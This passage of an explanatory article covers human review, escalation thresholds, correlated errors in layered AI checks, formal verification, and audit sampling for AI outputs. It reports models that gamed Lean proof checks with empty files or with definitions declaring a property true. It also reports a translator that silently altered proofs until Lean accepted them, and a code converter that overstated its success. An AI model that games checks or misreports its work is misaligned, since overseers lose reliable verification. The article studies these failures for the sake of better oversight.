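The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a side effect, the physician might have had no reason to object. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which will be more informative if its reviewers can question patients themselves.

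Doctronic will also relax its review over time. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. If 1% of renewals were wrong, a full review of 1,000 would include all ten errors, while a 10% sample would include one on average and none about a third of the time.

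### Reviewers' time and skill

There are often too few reviewers to check every case worth sending, although the escalation rule assumes there are enough. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, in understaffed programmes that expect more patients as guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

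When time runs short, the system should send only the cases that would benefit most from review, which is the same as raising c, the assumed cost of a review. A team that has time only for cases below 80% confidence is acting as if each review cost $150 instead of $20. If another reviewer would cost much less than $150 per case, the team should hire one.

Escalating more answers can raise the total cost if it overloads the reviewers. In the running example, with $20 reviews and a 5% reviewer error rate, escalating 400 answers cost less in total than escalating 200. If the extra work made reviewers hurry and doubled their error rate to 10%, the 400 reviews would leave 60 errors and bring the total cost to $68,000, compared with $54,000 for 200 careful reviews. A designer who escalates more answers should therefore check whether the reviewers remain as accurate.

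Reviewers may also lose skill if they stop doing the work themselves. Suppose their error rate on the 1,000 claims rises from 5% to 10% over several years. The cut-off for escalation then falls from 93% to 88%, so the second 200 answers, which are right 90% of the time, are no longer worth sending. The reviewers get half as many cases, and having less practice could weaken their skills further.

Trials like MASAI can't show whether this happens in practice, because they measure how well people work with the AI switched on, and a loss of skill would show up when it is switched off. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. In the medical question experiment, only 19% of people who saw unhedged AI answers searched the web themselves,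 compared with 93% of those without AI. People can evidently drop a habit of checking within minutes, but a 20-minute session can't show whether they would lose the ability to check. An employer could find out by having reviewers decide a share of cases without the model and tracking their accuracy over the years.

### Confident errors that never reach a reviewer

Even a perfect reviewer can't correct an answer that the system doesn't send for review. In the running example, 40 of the 100 errors are in the 800 unflagged answers. Better reviewers would reduce only the 10 errors that arise among the 200 escalated cases.

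Breast screening has the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the scores that two versions of Transpara gave to past mammograms from Norway. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share with the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one. Among interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer.

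Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist. Some of the tumours may not have been visible yet, so a second reader might not have found them all. The upgrade helped only with cancers that people were already finding, so a company that tested the new version only on those cancers would have overestimated how much safer it was.

Fixed triggers can catch some confident errors because they don't depend on the model's confidence, but they cover only dangers that somebody anticipated. Legion Health's pilot in Utah also renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce lists pregnancy, suicidality, severe side effects and signs of mania as grounds for immediate review by a clinician in that pilot, and patients can ask for a person at any time. If a patient mentions being pregnant and the system registers it, the request goes to a clinician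 even if the model estimates a 99% chance that the renewal is safe.

Random spot checks can also reveal errors that nobody anticipated. If a reviewer checks 80 of the 800 released answers, the sample will contain about four of the 40 errors. Even if the reviewer judges all 80 correctly, they can conclude only that the error rate among released answers is probably between 1% and 12%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a badly wrong threshold, but about 36 errors remain among the 720 unchecked answers.

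## Combining flags, cross-checks and human review

A layered system runs several checks on each answer, so that one check can catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth and compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic. If each layer misses an error with probability m, and the layers fail independently, then

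share of errors that pass every layer = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Three layers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 0.1% if they failed independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which independent protections all fail together once in ten billion times.

For two layers, the share of errors that passes both is m₁ times the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer also misses. Multiplying m₁ by m₂ instead assumes that the second layer is as good at catching the first layer's misses as it is at catching errors in general. But those misses are not a random sample of errors, since whatever hid them from the first layer may also hide them from the second. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about software security, which relies on reviewers and testers overlooking different flaws from the developer.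 If similar models write, defend and attack the code, they are more likely to overlook the same flaw.

### Three layers on the 1,000 claims

In the running example, the model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. The system flags 200 answers for a reviewer, including 60 of the errors, which leaves 40 confident errors among the other 800. A second model then judges those 800 claims, and the system also sends the reviewer any claim on which the two models disagree. The second model is right on 90% of all claims, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the errors received.

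If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first model's, it catches 36 of the 40 confident errors and misses 4. But it might make 30 of the same 40 errors.

| | Unrelated errors | 30 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors sent by the flag | 60 | 60 |
| Errors sent by the second model | 36 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer receives but doesn't correct | 19 | 14 |
| Errors that never reach the reviewer | 4 | 30 |
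| **Errors left** | **23** | **44** |

Without the second model, 52 errors would remain, so it removes 29 errors in one case and only 8 in the other, even though its accuracy is the same in both.

Multiplying the three miss rates gives 40% × 10% × 20% = 0.8%, or less than one error left out of 100. This is far too low even when the models' errors are unrelated, because the reviewer sees only the errors that the flag or the second model has caught. If s errors pass both machine checks and the reviewer misses a share m of the rest,

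errors left = s + m × (100 − s)

The example makes several other assumptions:

- The claims are yes/no, so two wrong models always agree.
- The second model judges each claim without seeing the first model's answer.
- The reviewer is equally good at correcting errors from either source, however many cases arrive.
- The reviewer never overturns a right answer.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last row uses the larger flag from earlier, which sends 400 answers and catches 80 errors. It assumes that the second model still misses the same share of the confident errors.

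| Change | Errors left, unrelated | Errors left, shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 44 |
| Reviewer corrects 90% of errors | 14 | 37 |
| Reviewer corrects every error | 4 | 30 |
| Reviewer overturns 5% of right answers | 34 | 53 |
| Larger flag | 22 | 32 |

The overlap between the two models' errors matters most. Without it, 23 errors remain instead of 44, while even a perfect reviewer would remove only 14 of the 44. When the models' errors are unrelated, the reviewer's mistakes account for 19 of the 23 errors left. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for curating battery data, explicitly assumes that reviewers are always right when it calculates the errors left after review. With the flag alone, that method would give 40 errors here instead of 52.

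Thirty shared errors out of 40 is pessimistic but possible with an error correlation of 0.4, at which the two models share 46 of the 100 errors. If those 46 were spread evenly between flagged and unflagged answers, about 18 would be among the 40, and the system would leave 35 errors.

### Tests of real layered systems

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication argument on systems that decide whether to block an AI agent's next action, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search the text of the action for dangerous patterns. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 560 actions that should be blocked.

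| Pair of layers | Each misses alone | Predicted to miss together | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Multiplying miss rates to estimate how often both checks would miss worked for the rules and a judge, but for two judges it underestimated the shared misses almost fivefold. Yang found no sign that the rules' misses were related to the judges', but the sample was too small to show that they were independent.

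The rules also had an advantage because their developers had used most of the test actions to write or improve them. On the 87 actions from a separate collection, the rules missed 53%. A layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what another layer misses, even if their errors were independent. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that the judges had collectively missed. Designers should therefore test how many errors a new layer catches that the existing layers miss, since its accuracy alone doesn't show this.

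One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a person instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is right only if a person is available and always makes the right decision.

Layers can also fail together because they receive the same bad input. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a system for copying entries from French medical directories of 1887–1906. Two models read each page, the system accepts what they agree on, and a person settles the rest. A second pair of models and another person do the same, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results. Yi multiplies the four models' error rates to get a limit on the final error rate of about one field in 27,000 for the page tested.

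Two errors remained among that page's 380 fields. One was in the name Taibout, which was split across two lines with a hyphen. Claude and Qwen both read it as "Taitbout", so the first half of the system accepted that spelling. In the second half, Llama read "Taitbout", Grok read "Taihout", and the person chose "Taitbout". The two halves agreed, so the name never reached the final reviewer. The other error was a missing accent that looked like a speck on the page. Four models from different companies and a human reader didn't prevent these errors because they all relied on the same unclear print. One person was also both a reader and the final reviewer, so the human checks were less independent than the design intended.

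InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a 2026 benchmark of six reliability layers. Voting and self-correction only sorted the records, withholding doubtful ones, and did not recover accuracy. Voting has raised accuracy in some other tests. InfoQ advises engineers to track yield as well as accuracy. In the running example, the flag lowers the number of right answers released without review from 900 to 760. Each further layer that only withholds answers will usually lower that number again.

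The best evidence that a combined system can work comes from land records in Bangladesh. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, describe a system now in government use. A small model reads each handwritten page and drafts the record. A person checks the page quickly if the model gave every token in every field a probability of at least 99% and no fixed rule raised a warning. Other pages get a full review, and a second person approves every record.

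On index pages from 15 villages that the model had not seen in training, the confidence rule alone sent 2,702 pages (52.8%) to the quick check, and 19 of these contained an error. It sent 97.2% of all the wrong pages to full review. Its AUROC was 0.95, much higher than the 0.63 to 0.75 that token probabilities reached on difficult factual questions. A likely reason is that a model divides its probability between similar digits when a handwritten digit is unclear, but can assign a high probability to a false fact.

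Munim and colleagues also timed four operators, who worked three times as fast with the drafts as when typing index pages by hand. Of 60 checked drafts, 59 were fully correct, compared with 56 of 60 typed pages. The test was small, but it measured the finished work of people and model together, which few studies do.

### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, and how much weaker depends on the errors the models share. If two models are each wrong on 100 of the 1,000 claims, the odds that the first is wrong on a given claim are 1 to 9 before anyone consults the second.

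| Error correlation | Odds that the first model is wrong, after disagreement | After agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 81 |
| 0.4 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 18 |

When two models' errors are unrelated, disagreement multiplies the odds of an error by nine and agreement divides them by nine. When their errors have a correlation of 0.4, disagreement is rarer but still multiplies the odds by nine, while agreement only halves them. A designer can therefore act on a disagreement between equally accurate models without knowing how correlated their errors are, but has to know the correlation before relying on their agreement.

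### Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion

Yang's rules worked well alongside a judge partly because they didn't ask a model for its view. Several other checks have this property.

| Check | What it can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Whether a program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Untested inputs and wrong expected outputs |
| Formal proof checking | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | A statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
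| Database lookup | Whether a record exists and contains certain words | Gaps in the database, and real passages that don't support the point |
| Retrieved sources | What a document contains | Wrong or outdated documents, and a model's misreading of them |

**Running code.** In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) used language models to convert code from the Oracle database system to PostgreSQL, then compared its behaviour with that of the original code on a real Oracle database. Of 216 units tested, 108 were demonstrably correct. The converting system reported more success than this, and installing without an error was little evidence that the code was correct. A model judging whether the conversions preserved the code's meaning changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items when asked again, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove random variation.

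Running code against tests does not remove shared errors if models also wrote the expected outputs. Wu and colleagues built programming tests from majority votes, and about 13% of the expected outputs were wrong. A program that made the same mistake as the majority would pass.

**Formal proof checking.** A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. But somebody has to translate the original claim into Lean's language, and if the translation is wrong, Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

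*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches a maximum. The correct version states that there is one point where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point. With two phrases swapped, it states that for every point there is some point where the value is at least as high, which is trivially true because each point matches itself. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first five translations that passed Lean's check were empty files. The researchers then required the files to have content, and got a definition that declared the property to be true. After they added an instruction against this, they got a correct definition with no theorem.

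Translation can even hide the errors the check is supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, about 11 times the rate. A common cause was that a student's mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, produced a statement Lean couldn't process. The system kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which silently fixed the mistake.

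The same problem affects programs with formal specifications, which state exactly what the program must do. An audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found 21 specifications that misinterpreted the original task. The problem predates language models. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise their specifications many times to match the behaviour they intended.

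**Lookups and retrieved sources.** A program could have caught the invented quotation in *Noland* by searching for it in the text of *Schimmel v. Levin*. A program that checked only whether the case existed would have missed the error, because the case is real. Even an exact match doesn't show that a passage supports the lawyer's argument or that a later court hasn't overruled the case. Someone has to read the source to answer those questions. If two models read it, they can misread it in the same way or rely on the same outdated document.

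### Auditing a random sample of accepted answers

Unlike these other checks, a spot check of the answers the system accepted can show how many errors the whole system lets through, if the random sample is large enough.

The calculation behind Shen's certificate gives the size needed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when a share r of accepted answers is wrong, an auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r)

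That is 59 answers for an error rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing companies that run language models, points out that the sample size does not depend on how many answers the system produces, so auditing a large system takes relatively little work. Its version of the formula also allows for missed errors. If the auditor recognises only 80% of errors, r becomes 0.8 × r, and the sample for a 1% error rate rises from 299 to 373 answers.

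Estimating the error rate takes more work than detecting that errors exist. For a margin of error of e, the sample is about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) ÷ e²

An error rate near 5% requires about 460 answers for a margin of two percentage points and about 1,800 for one point.

A smaller audit can still reveal a serious overlap between the models' errors. In the three-layer example with unrelated errors, the system accepts 688 answers without review, and 4 of them (0.6%) are wrong. With 30 shared errors, it accepts about 744, and 4% are wrong. If the system ran at these rates on a large number of claims, a random sample of 200 accepted answers would contain about one error in the first case and eight in the second. Judged by the reviewer's workload alone, the system with shared errors would look better, because it sends fewer cases for review.

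Yi's system included such an audit, in which a person checked 60 fields that the models had agreed on and found no errors. By the first formula, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, while Yi's multiplication for one pair of models predicted less than 0.4%. Confirming that prediction would require checking about 750 fields without finding an error. An auditor looking at the same faint print could also repeat the system's mistake, so an audit should use better evidence than the system had, such as a clearer copy or a second historical record.

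The error rate among accepted answers is different from the share of errors that escape. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity that links them, which can be rearranged as

share of errors that escape = error rate among accepted answers × share accepted ÷ original error rate

With shared errors, about 30% of the model's errors go undetected (4% × 74.4% ÷ 10%). A manager who hears that 96% of accepted answers are right may not realise this.

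Auditors should examine finished outputs as well as individual checks. In *Verify What Matters* (2026), people reviewed a system that generates videos and checks them as it works. They confirmed 99.71% of the checks that the system had passed. Yet 3 of 50 finished videos that had passed every stage contained visible faults. Each video goes through many checks, so small miss rates add up, and some faults may be ones that no check covers.

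Confidence can help organise an audit even if it is badly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) divides answers into groups by confidence, samples at random within each group, and weights each result by the group's size. Suppose an auditor checks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers from the running example and finds 30 errors in the flagged sample and 5 in the unflagged one. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 17.5%, but the correct, weighted figure is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

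Choi and colleagues tested grouping answers by confidence on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro. With 200 human checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more checks, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helps only a little, and it can hurt if the auditor divides the checks badly among the groups.

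Using another model as the auditor saves less human work than it seems to, because people still have to measure how often that model accepts right and wrong answers. Choi and colleagues found that a model auditor would reduce the number of human checks for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many human checks as having people audit the answers directly. The measured rates may also not apply to another system, so *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a fresh random sample.

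A system that is accurate on average can still be weak in some areas. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. In the Bangladeshi land records, 0.7% of the quick-checked pages were wrong overall, but the rate was above 1% in 5 of the 15 villages. Munim and colleagues therefore recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of its quick-checked pages.
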